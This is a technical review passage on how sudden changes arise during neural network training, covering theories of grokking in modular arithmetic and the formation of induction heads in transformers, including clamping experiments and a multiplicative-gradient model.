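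As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, while generalising networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. But the norm varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the generalising ones. The team suspect that the norm varies partly because some sets of key frequencies require a smaller norm than others.

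The theory also predicts that a network that has grokked can stop generalising if researchers remove most of its training data and keep training it, because memorising becomes the more efficient option again. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the full table of 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes. On small enough subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

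Final accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset but hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The networks saw no new examples, so this differs from the forgetting that often happens when a network trains on a new task. The team also found ungrokking on other arithmetic and symmetry tasks, and in most of them the transition again did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because the team predicted it and, to their knowledge, nobody had reported it before.

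Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might keep a mixture of both. Its test accuracy would then rise late but stop partway, which the team call *semi-grokking*. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since training could also settle on one circuit. The team trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy.

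Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The team suspect it had found a more efficient general circuit. They also expect many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training, so the count of six depends partly on when the team ended the runs.

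No single critical dataset size fits both sets of experiments. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with only 800–1,000. If circuit efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the initial weights and the course of training also affect which circuits a network finds.

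### Rival explanations and the role of weight decay

The circuit efficiency explanation relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking on their division table without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent may itself tend towards solutions with small weights, and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why grokking is slower and harder to produce without weight decay, but they did not test the idea.

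*Omnigrok* attributes the delay to the size of the initial weights. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data quickly, but it generalises only once its parameter norm has fallen to a moderate range, and weight decay lowers the norm slowly. Liu and colleagues used unusually large initial weights to induce grokking on tasks other than arithmetic. Too much weight decay should also be harmful, because it pushes the norm below the useful range. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports this pattern in very small networks. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero.

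This account is compatible with circuit efficiency, which doesn't explain why networks learn the generalising solution slowly. Large initial weights can cause that slowness, although Varma and colleagues expect it to have a different cause on arithmetic tasks.

Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe grokking as a move from *lazy* training to feature learning. In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their initial values that the network mostly recombines the features it started with. This can be enough to fit the training set, but the network generalises only when it learns features suited to the task. Large initial weights tend to keep training lazy, so this account overlaps with *Omnigrok*. Kumar and colleagues' account does not need weight decay in principle, because the training loss alone could change the features. But it cannot cover every case, since Miller and colleagues found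 grokking in linear regression, which has no features to learn.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that rounding errors can stop networks without weight decay from grokking. In these networks, the logits keep growing. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, adds up the exponentials of all the logits. If the right answer's logit leads by 25, each wrong answer contributes only about 10⁻¹¹ as much to this sum as the right one. A computer that stores about seven significant digits rounds this away, so the calculated loss is exactly zero and training stops. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*, and they prevented it by using a more stable function. A failure to grok without weight decay may therefore be due to rounding, and does not by itself prove that the general circuit needs weight decay.

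Tian's (2025) theory of two-layer networks divides training into three stages. In the first, lazy stage, the output layer fits the data using hidden units that are still close to random. Each hidden unit then learns a feature independently. In the last stage the units interact, and those with similar responses push each other apart. The lazy stage agrees with the account of Kumar and colleagues. But Tian predicts that the time to grok is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so without weight decay the network would never grok.

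In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) tested the theory on addition modulo 71 with 2,016 training pairs. The table gives the median epoch at which test accuracy passed 50%, over five seeds for each strength except the weakest.

| Weight decay | Epoch at 50% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,094 (one seed) |
| 0.00005 | 312 |
| 0.0001 | 174 |
| 0.0002 | 101 |
| 0.0005 | 102 |

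Halving the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0001 multiplied the time to grok by 1.7, and halving it again multiplied the time by 1.8. Both are close to the predicted factor of 2. Raising weight decay above 0.0002 made no difference. Without weight decay, none of 15 seeds grokked within 400 epochs, but that may have been too short, since the network with the weakest weight decay needed more than 1,000. Softmax collapse cannot be the reason they didn't grok, because Xu trained with squared error, which does not use a softmax.

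Xu's main test is whether similar units repel each other. According to the theory's formula, the interaction between two units should have the opposite sign to the similarity that remains between them after allowing for the other units. Xu checked the 200 most similar pairs at five checkpoints in each of five seeds. Median agreement with the predicted sign rose from 86.5% at epoch 50 to 98.5% at epoch 300.

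This agreement says nothing about training, because it follows from how Xu calculated the two quantities. Let *F* be the matrix of the units' activations, *K* = *F*ᵀ*F*, and *η* the weight decay. The interactions are the entries of *B* = (*K* + *ηI*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, and the remaining similarities are the entries of *K* − *KBK*. The definition of *B* gives *KB* = *I* − *ηB*, so

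*K* − *KBK* = *ηI* − *η*²*B*

For any two different units, the similarity is therefore −*η*² times the interaction, so the two have opposite signs in every network, trained or untrained. Any result below 100% must be numerical error. Evidence for repulsion would have to show similar units moving apart. Over the same epochs, the median similarity of the 200 most similar pairs rose from 0.20 to 0.64, although Xu reselected the pairs at each checkpoint.

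Xu also looked for a sign of the interacting stage in the weight updates. When the hidden units squared their inputs, the updates narrowed to two main directions in all 15 networks that grokked, about 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%. With ReLU, a standard activation function that sets negative values to zero, all 15 networks also grokked, but none showed this narrowing. The narrowing therefore seems to be an after-effect of grokking in one kind of network.

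Most of these explanations can be true together. A network may start in the lazy regime because its weights are large, learn general features slowly, and then shift towards them because they need a smaller weight norm per logit. Researchers disagree mainly about what drives the shift when there is no weight decay. To settle this, they could train networks without weight decay but with a stable softmax, and measure whether the circuits that take over still have the smaller norm per logit.

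### What a finite-size test has to show

In physics, a phase transition strictly involves a jump that exists only in the limit of infinite size. Water freezes at a sharp temperature because even a drop contains an enormous number of molecules. In a cluster of a few dozen, the change would be spread over a range of temperatures. Physicists therefore compare systems of different sizes, since one steep curve can't establish a phase transition.

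Such a comparison needs a size that researchers can increase without changing what kind of system it is, and an *order parameter*, a number that measures how organised the system is internally. As the system grows, the change in the order parameter must become steeper and settle at a common point. The variation between repeated runs at that point must also keep growing with size. If it levels off, the change is a smooth crossover, which would stay gradual at any size.

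Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition. They used the modulus *p* as the size and varied the fraction of the table in the training set. Their order parameter *m* measures how far the network's activations on held-out examples are concentrated in a few directions:

*m* = log(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others)

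They trained 50 seeds for every combination of 13 primes and ten training fractions. In a second round, they used six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions. The change in *m* became steeper as *p* increased. To locate a common point, the team calculated

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²)

where the angle brackets stand for an average over seeds. *U* depends on the relative spread of the values of *m* and not on their overall scale, so at a true transition the curves for different sizes should cross at the same fraction. They crossed at around 39% of the table in the first round and 42% in the second, where the crossings also lay closer together.

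The variation between seeds kept growing with *p*, and a formula for unlimited growth fitted it better than one that levels off. The two formulas differed substantially on a standard measure of fit, by 11.4 in the first round and 16.8 in the second. However, the team tested only one simple formula that levels off, and the sizes span less than a factor of ten.

The results do not establish whether the transition was first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two states can exist side by side at the transition point, so some seeds should be organised and others not. At the two largest primes, *U* became negative, which hints at a first-order transition, but the seeds still formed a single group, as expected in a continuous one.

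This is the most careful case for calling grokking a phase transition, but the transition occurs as the amount of training data changes. The team varied the training fraction and measured *m* late in training, so their result does not show that a single network passes through a phase transition over time. Their runs also lasted at most 40,000 steps. Networks with less data take much longer to grok, so some of those below the boundary might have grokked with more time. One network in Varma and colleagues' experiments generalised fully from 12% of its table, after 18 million epochs. The architectures differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but longer runs would show whether the boundary moves.

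### Barriers, noise and glass

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a network before grokking is in a *metastable* state, meaning that a barrier separates it from a more stable one. Very pure water is in such a state when it stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. Training usually calculates each update from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise, and they propose that this noise eventually pushes the network over the barrier.

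They studied a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. A penalty on large weights created states in which the network had learned only one feature, or neither. From random initial weights, the network learned both in about ten epochs. When they started it with only one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. When they started it with neither, it learned them one at a time, taking more than 10,000 epochs in total.

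In physics, the average time *τ* to escape over a barrier of height Δ*E* at temperature *T* follows

ln *τ* = ln *τ*₀ + Δ*E*/*T*

where *τ*₀ is a constant. For a network, the learning rate divided by the batch size plays the part of temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds at each, and the formula explained 99% of the variation. The barrier that they inferred was about 50 times higher than the lowest path over it, which they attribute to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

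The experiments show that noise can free a trapped network, but they don't show that grokking networks are trapped. The pair had to put their network into the metastable state, because a randomly initialised one did not get stuck. A linear network also cannot memorise its training set. They did reproduce a delayed fall in test error by training on only 25 examples. But they report a batch size of 64 for this experiment, so unless they sampled examples repeatedly, each update used the whole training set and no batch noise could have caused the escape.

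The same problem arises in the standard examples of grokking. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. used the whole training set for every update, and their networks still grokked. The steady progress during the plateau is also evidence against both Millidge's random search and the idea that generalisation depends on a lucky push.

Physicists also disagree about whether grokking involves a barrier. Rubin and colleagues (2024) described it as a first-order transition in which the barrier comes from entropy, a measure of how many sets of weights produce a given state. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallise, and its disordered structure settles gradually without crossing a sharp boundary. Bi and colleagues argue that their common crossing point and growing variation fit a transition better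 than a general slowdown. Their argument would be stronger if the crossing point stayed the same with longer training.

### Cascades in the gradient

Another proposal is to look for a critical point in the gradient, which has one number for each weight. Each weight becomes a point in an artificial graph. Weights with unusually large gradients pass part of their value to their neighbours, which may pass it on in turn. The size of the largest cascade grows roughly as *N*ᴰ, where *N* is the number of weights. Random, unrelated gradients give *D* = 1, so a different value means that the gradients of different weights are correlated.

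In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) applied the method to small networks learning XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. *D* rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. But XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so there were no unseen examples to which they could generalise late.

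On addition modulo 59, which does have a test set, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) found the opposite change, with *D* falling from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after. The XOR paper calls the signature in modular addition identical, but the two tasks share only the crossing of 1. In both, *D* passes through 1 and ends up on the other side, which counts against Wang's suggestion that *D* = 1 attracts both systems, because an attracting value should hold *D* there.

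As a control, Wang examined networks that never grokked and found that *D* stayed above 1. This comparison is imperfect because the networks that grokked came from six chosen widths, while the others came from every available width. The crossing also became visible only when Wang aligned the runs by when each one grokked, so it could not have been used to predict that time. The method also increases size by widening the network, which Bi and colleagues avoid because it changes the model along with the size.

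### How easily grokking fails

All of these theories have to allow for how much the outcome depends on small choices. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani counted how many seeds generalised under each condition instead of relying on single runs. A seed counted if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out examples. Held-out accuracy lagged only briefly behind training accuracy in these networks, so the results are more about whether a network generalises than why it does so late.

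The share of possible inputs used for training had a large effect. On *ab* + *cd* modulo 7, none of three seeds generalised with 5% of the inputs, and all three did with 10%. Modulo 10, none of five generalised with 10%, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. This fits the idea of a critical dataset size, but the threshold also depended on the number of possible answers. With 2,000 training examples, all ten seeds generalised modulo 8, but only four did modulo 10. Changing the formula to (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) made little difference.

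The pattern was less regular close to the threshold. When models were trained on 30% of the inputs for a smaller task, *ab* + *c*, all ten seeds generalised modulo 6 but none did modulo 5. Ootani attributes this to some moduli dividing evenly into the ten input digits.

Even rounding errors could change the outcome of a single run. Changing the number of processor threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, but it reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor reversed it for 19 of 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall success rate. In Ootani's early runs, with one seed per condition, graphics processors had seemed to suppress grokking, but the effect disappeared with more seeds.

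## Induction heads: watching a circuit form in language models

Language models can also change suddenly during training, even when they never see the same text twice. Unlike networks that grok, these models have no fixed training set to memorise first. The best-documented case is the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues followed these heads through training and asked how much of a model's in-context learning depends on them.

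### How two heads form one circuit

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key at every position so far. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the head attends to each position. The head then uses these weights to average the values, which carry the information it copies, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream.

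In the sequence A B C A B, the circuit has to predict C at the second B. The previous-token head attends from C to the first B, one position back, and writes B's identity into the residual stream at C's position. It uses different directions from those that hold C's own identity, so the stream there now encodes both that the current token is C and that the previous one was B.

The induction head, in a later layer, uses these two facts separately:

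| Part of the induction head | Position | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Query | second B | the current token, B |
| Key | C | the preceding token, B |
| Value | C | the token itself, C |

The query and the key match because both represent B, so the head attends to C. The value then carries C's identity to the current position and raises C's logit. The match doesn't depend on C's identity, so the head would attend to any other token in its place.

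A single ordinary layer of attention can't do this, because its key at C's position depends only on C. No earlier layer has added the information that B came before it. Researchers call the two-layer arrangement K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this description in a comment published with the paper. His team replaced each head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss difference from ablating the head this recovered. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and extending the match from one preceding token to two recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

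The same behaviour can come from a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, which the induction head then shifts forward by one. They define induction heads by behaviour because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. The test uses repeated random tokens to rule out heads that merely copy earlier words likely to fit. Suppose a random sequence of 50 tokens appears twice in a row. The token at position 60 first occurred at position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11. The *prefix-matching score* is the average share of a head's attention on this expected position. An induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

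### A change early in training

Most of the 34 transformers were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had MLPs while others had only attention. Each small model trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the team saved 200 checkpoints of each, one every 50 steps. Six larger models had between 13 million and 13 billion weights. The team had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of these, most of them at twice the step number of the previous one.

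The team measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages. A model that uses earlier text well has a lower loss at token 500 than at token 50, so its score is negative, and a more negative score means the extra context helps more. The two positions are arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) before the change and about 0.4 nats after it. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. More than 75% of the final gap developed in a window that the team puts at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion for the small models in their training details. The window was perhaps 1–2% of training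 for the large models but about a fifth for the small ones, so whether it counts as narrow depends on the run.

Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The training loss also had a bump there, a short stretch in which it fell more steeply than just before or after. This was the only time in training when the loss began to fall faster. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

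Predictions for single tokens changed as we would expect from the circuit. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies whatever came next last time explains this error, but a general improvement in language ability would not.

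Olsson and colleagues argue that no scheduled change in the training settings caused the transition. This is not quite as clear for the small models, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, inside their transition window. But the schedule cannot be the whole cause, since one-layer models showed no transition.

### From causal evidence to correlation

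The best evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads comes from more than 50,000 ablations. The team removed one head's output at a time while keeping the later heads' attention patterns as they were in the intact model. Otherwise, removing a previous-token head would also make the induction head attend to the wrong position. Keeping the patterns fixed means each ablation measures what a head contributes through its output, excluding its effect on where other heads attend.

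In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Ablation is especially informative in these models because the logits are approximately the sum of one contribution from each head and a term that depends only on the current token. That term cannot use earlier text, so in-context learning has to come from the heads.

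MLPs make the results harder to interpret. An MLP might use information from two heads but work well enough with one, so removing either one alone would have little effect and both would look unimportant. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the score. The score can also be misleading. In the attention-only models, removing a head that wasn't an induction head usually increased the score, apparently because the model became worse at ordinary prediction and had more to gain from context.

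A change to the architecture provides evidence about how the ability develops. The team let every head blend each key with the one before it:

new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With these *smeared keys*, the key at C's position can include B without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition and gained in-context learning, and two-layer models gained it earlier than ordinary models with the same training. The team says deeper models also gain it earlier, but they present smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

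In-context learning jumped even in a model with one layer of attention when smeared keys gave it access to the preceding token. A general ability to combine layers might produce both induction heads and in-context learning in larger models, but it cannot explain the jump in this one, which has no second attention layer. However, smeared keys would help any mechanism that uses the preceding token, so the experiment does not single out induction heads.

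The team had no ablations for the large models, because the computation needed grows faster than the size of the model. Their evidence was the matching timing and some striking examples. In the model with 13 billion weights, one head that met the definition of an induction head also attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another handled lists in which each line was labelled by type: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. These heads can evidently match more than identical tokens, but a few examples don't show how much of the model's in-context learning the heads account for.

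Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim about large models is also weaker for the end of training than for the transition. The score stayed near 0.4 nats afterwards, but the loss at token 50 kept falling, so additional mechanisms may have come to contribute to the same gap. The claim also depends on the definition of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt to a different set of attention heads, called function vector heads.

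### Predicting when induction heads form

If the transition depends on the training setup, its timing should be predictable. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size *B*, the number of sequences in each update, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. For each model, they fitted three straight lines to the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training, and defined emergence as the point where the flat early line meets the rising one.

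Across 35 models, including six from the Pythia family, the number of updates *U* before emergence followed

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Multiplying the number of updates by *B* × *C* gives the number of tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 sequences, it predicts about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore appear after fewer updates but more tokens, so they don't appear at a fixed token count.

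Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights, but all the models above 350 million weights came from Pythia and used the same batch size and context size.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts include the same factor, *B* × *C*. When the team fitted the formula to 28 models and used it to predict the number of updates for the other seven, it usually explained 80–90% of the variation. The timing also varied little across three random seeds in the six settings they repeated.

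The formula is less accurate outside the conditions it was fitted to. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update. For that setup, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge at about 370 million tokens, but the reported transition began at around a billion. The sequences were four times as long as any in the fit, the learning rate rose much more slowly, and the two teams used different methods to locate the change. The constant 13.26 probably reflects some of these choices.

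### What the training text has to contain

Induction heads are useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues separated two aspects of repetition. *Frequency* is how often token A appears again after an earlier A B, and *reliability* is how often B then follows. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English, set both values, and trained 60 two-layer models.

Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 90% of the time, induction heads formed. With the numbers reversed they did not, although repeated pairs made up 9% of the text in both cases. The boundary between success and failure lay near

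reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

For example, at a frequency of 1%, B would have to follow about 89% of the time, compared with about 20% at a frequency of 50%.

In a further experiment with fully artificial text, repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, although other measures showed partial signs of induction. Natural language also has a few very common words and groups of words that behave alike, but these two properties mattered only near the boundary.

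Induction heads also failed to form in models trained on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, apparently because short passages contain few repeats. In another comment on the original paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction from artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that a simpler strategy can also delay the circuit's formation. The team trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before it, under rules the model had to work out from the sequence itself. The models first gave all symbols equal probability, then adopted the simpler strategy of favouring symbols that had been common so far in the sequence. They later switched rapidly to counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current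 one.

### Which examples matter while the circuit forms

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, study the timing through the training data by estimating how much learning to predict one token helps with predicting another. They sample many slightly different sets of weights near a checkpoint that still fit the data well, and record the loss on both tokens for each set. If the two losses rise and fall together, training on one token should help with the other.

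This influence should change during a transition. Suppose a share *p* of the sampled weights contains a working circuit, which lowers the loss on the two tokens by *d*₁ and *d*₂. The difference between weights with and without the circuit then adds

*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂

to the covariance of the losses. If the circuit lowers both losses by 2, this term is 1 when half the weights contain it, but only 0.36 when 90% do.

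The team trained a Pythia model with 14 million parameters from scratch and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated patterns rose sharply as the induction score rose. The team then gave such patterns extra weight in training for a limited time. This sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when the extra weight was applied as the circuit began to form than when it was applied earlier. This experiment is better evidence than the simultaneous rise in the two measures, because the team changed the data and observed the effect on the circuit.

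In the public Pythia models, influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to shift at around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that prefix matching in these models starts to rise at about step 390, so the peak in influence comes far too late to show when the circuit first appeared. The decline fits Tigges and colleagues' (2024) finding that the induction circuit itself weakens later in training.

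### When checkpoints are too far apart

Olsson and colleagues saved checkpoints of their larger models so far apart that the gaps can hide how quickly changes happened and in what order. Where the number of tokens per step stayed constant, they saved checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. A score that climbed steadily from 2.2 to 4.2 billion tokens would look the same in these checkpoints as one that jumped at 3 billion. Induction heads could also form well over a thousand steps before or after in-context learning improved, and the two would still seem to coincide.

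The small models have about 40 checkpoints in their window, so checkpoint spacing can't explain the steep rise in those models. The case for a sudden change in large models therefore relies partly on their resemblance to small ones.

Some public collections of checkpoints start too late to capture the transition. The first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. Even Aoyama and colleagues saved their own models only every 100 million tokens after the first 100 million, so the exact moment of emergence has to be estimated from fitted lines.

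Widely spaced checkpoints would also hide short delays between a mechanism and its effect. In their runs, the share of repeated tokens that the model predicted correctly rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. Part of this delay comes from the measure, because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token moves from last place to second in the model's ranking. More frequent checkpoints would show which change came first, but not whether one part of the circuit needs another. Singh and colleagues used clamping to test for that dependence.

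## Interventions during training: what has to form first

If one part of a circuit always appears before another, the later part may depend on the earlier one, or the earlier part may be easier to learn or useful on more of the training examples. Checkpoints from an ordinary run look the same in all three cases.

Researchers can test whether one part of a network depends on another that forms earlier by intervening during training. If it does, preventing the earlier part should stop or delay the later one, and supplying the earlier part in advance should make the later one form sooner. If the two parts only develop at different speeds, neither change should affect the later part. Ablating parts of a finished network cannot replace this test, because a part may be necessary only while the network learns. Chen and colleagues cite Ranadive and colleagues (2023), who found that image classifiers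 need neurons specialised in single classes only briefly, early in training.

### A task that calls for an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues studied induction heads in a setting small enough that they could retrain the network many times. Each training sequence shows two different handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0, the label that followed A. They chose the labels at random for every sequence, so the network had to look the answer up in the input because it could not learn a fixed label for each character.

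An induction circuit can predict the label of a repeated character by finding the character's earlier occurrence and copying the label after it. The main experiments used 50 characters and five labels, which gave 78,400 different training sequences. The transformer had two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLPs.

Guessing among five labels would give 20% accuracy. The network soon reached 50% and stayed there for a long time, because it had learned to favour the two labels in the sequence but had not learned to choose between them. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also handled characters it had never trained on and pairs of labels it had never seen together.

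All eight heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. The team also trained the network again with only one second-layer head switched on, and repeated this for each of the eight. Every head learned the task alone, more slowly than the full set, and the loss still fell suddenly after a plateau. Extra heads therefore speed up learning but don't cause the sudden change. This contradicts Barez and colleagues, who cite the eight-head experiment as a case where each head develops gradually and the sharp change comes from their combined effect.

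These runs also show that the order in which heads emerge depends on which other heads are present. The head that learned fastest when trained alone was also the first to emerge in the full network. But the second to emerge was one of the slowest when trained alone, perhaps because it benefited from the head that was already working.

### Supplying one part at a time

The sudden change must come from something inside a single circuit. Singh and colleagues divided the circuit's work into five steps:

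| Step | Layer | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Attend to the previous token |
| 2 | 1 | Copy that token's content to the current position |
| 3 | 2 | Read the query, key and value from the right directions in the residual stream |
| 4 | 2 | Match the query to the correct key |
| 5 | 2 | Copy the value to the output |

They then clamped some of these steps from the start of training, setting each one's activations to what a perfect version would produce, and let the network learn the rest.

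Clamping the weights instead is simpler, but it gave misleading results. The team gave a new network the trained first layer of another one. The second layer learned much faster when the two networks had started from the same random seed. Each network stores the information in its own directions, so even a perfect first layer helps little until the second layer has learned to read those directions.

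With activations clamped, the loss curves differed greatly according to what was left to learn:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Sudden change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 | Steps 2–5 | Similar sudden change |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3–5 | Sharper change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (step 5 and reading the value) | Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 iterations |
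| Steps 1 and 2, and copying | Matching (step 4 and reading the query and key) | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

In a smooth exponential, the loss falls by the same proportion in each equal stretch of training, so it falls fastest at the start and has no plateau. The team took this shape as a sign that no hidden interaction remained among the parts still being learned, so they grouped the five steps into three subcircuits: the previous-token subcircuit (steps 1 and 2), matching, and copying. Earlier work had mostly expected the previous-token and matching parts, but researchers often assumed copying was easy and paid it less attention.

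Attention to the previous token is a common progress measure for induction heads, but the result for step 1 suggests that it can mislead. A network that had perfect previous-token attention from the beginning still went through much the same plateau and drop, so that pattern is evidently not enough to start the rest. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. The team suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying, which would fit their ablations of the finished network.

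The change was shorter when the whole first layer was supplied, which is better evidence of dependence, though part of the shortening may come from how the team supplied the layer. In an ordinary network, the second layer has to separate the current token's identity from the previous token's in the residual stream. The clamp provided the two separately, which made the second layer's task somewhat easier.

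### More characters delay matching, more labels delay copying

The three subcircuits also explain why some versions of the task take longer to learn. Adding either characters or labels delayed the sudden change. To find out why, the team trained matching and copying separately, each time supplying the other two subcircuits.

Matching took longer to learn when the network had more characters to distinguish, and copying took much longer when it had more labels to reproduce. Neither change slowed the other process. When the team supplied only the previous-token subcircuit and let matching and copying develop together, adding either characters or labels caused a delay, and the team could no longer tell from the curves which part was responsible.

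The division into subcircuits appeared with all five sets of initial weights. The number of labels had a less consistent effect, and in some runs networks learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they tested only small networks on this artificial task.

### Why parts that multiply each other change suddenly

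To see how three gradual processes can produce one sudden change, Singh and colleagues extended a model by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022). In its simplest form, each subcircuit is a single number, *a*, *b* or *c*, and the network works only as well as their product. The target is 1, so the loss is

*L* = (1 − *abc*)² / 2

The size of the gradient on *a*, which determines how far each update moves it, is

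(1 − *abc*) × *bc*

Suppose all three numbers start at 0.1. The product *bc* is 0.01, so the gradient on *a* is about 0.01. Increasing *a* barely lowers the loss because *b* and *c* are still small. If we clamp *c* at 1, the gradient on *a* is (1 − 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.099. If we clamp both *b* and *c* at 1, it is 0.9.

The table also gives the number of updates until the product reaches 0.5, if each update moves a number by 0.01 times its gradient.

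| Clamped at 1 | Gradient on *a* at the start | Updates until *abc* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | about 920 |
| *c* | 0.099 | about 230 |
| *b* and *c* | 0.9 | about 60 |

With nothing clamped, the product has risen only from 0.001 to about 0.006 after 460 updates, half the time learning takes. The three numbers have been growing, but the loss has hardly moved. As each number grows, it increases the gradient on the others, so they speed up together. With only *a* left to learn, the gradient is 1 − *a*, which is largest at the start, and the loss falls as a smooth exponential. As the team supplied more of the transformer's circuit, its loss curves changed in the same way.

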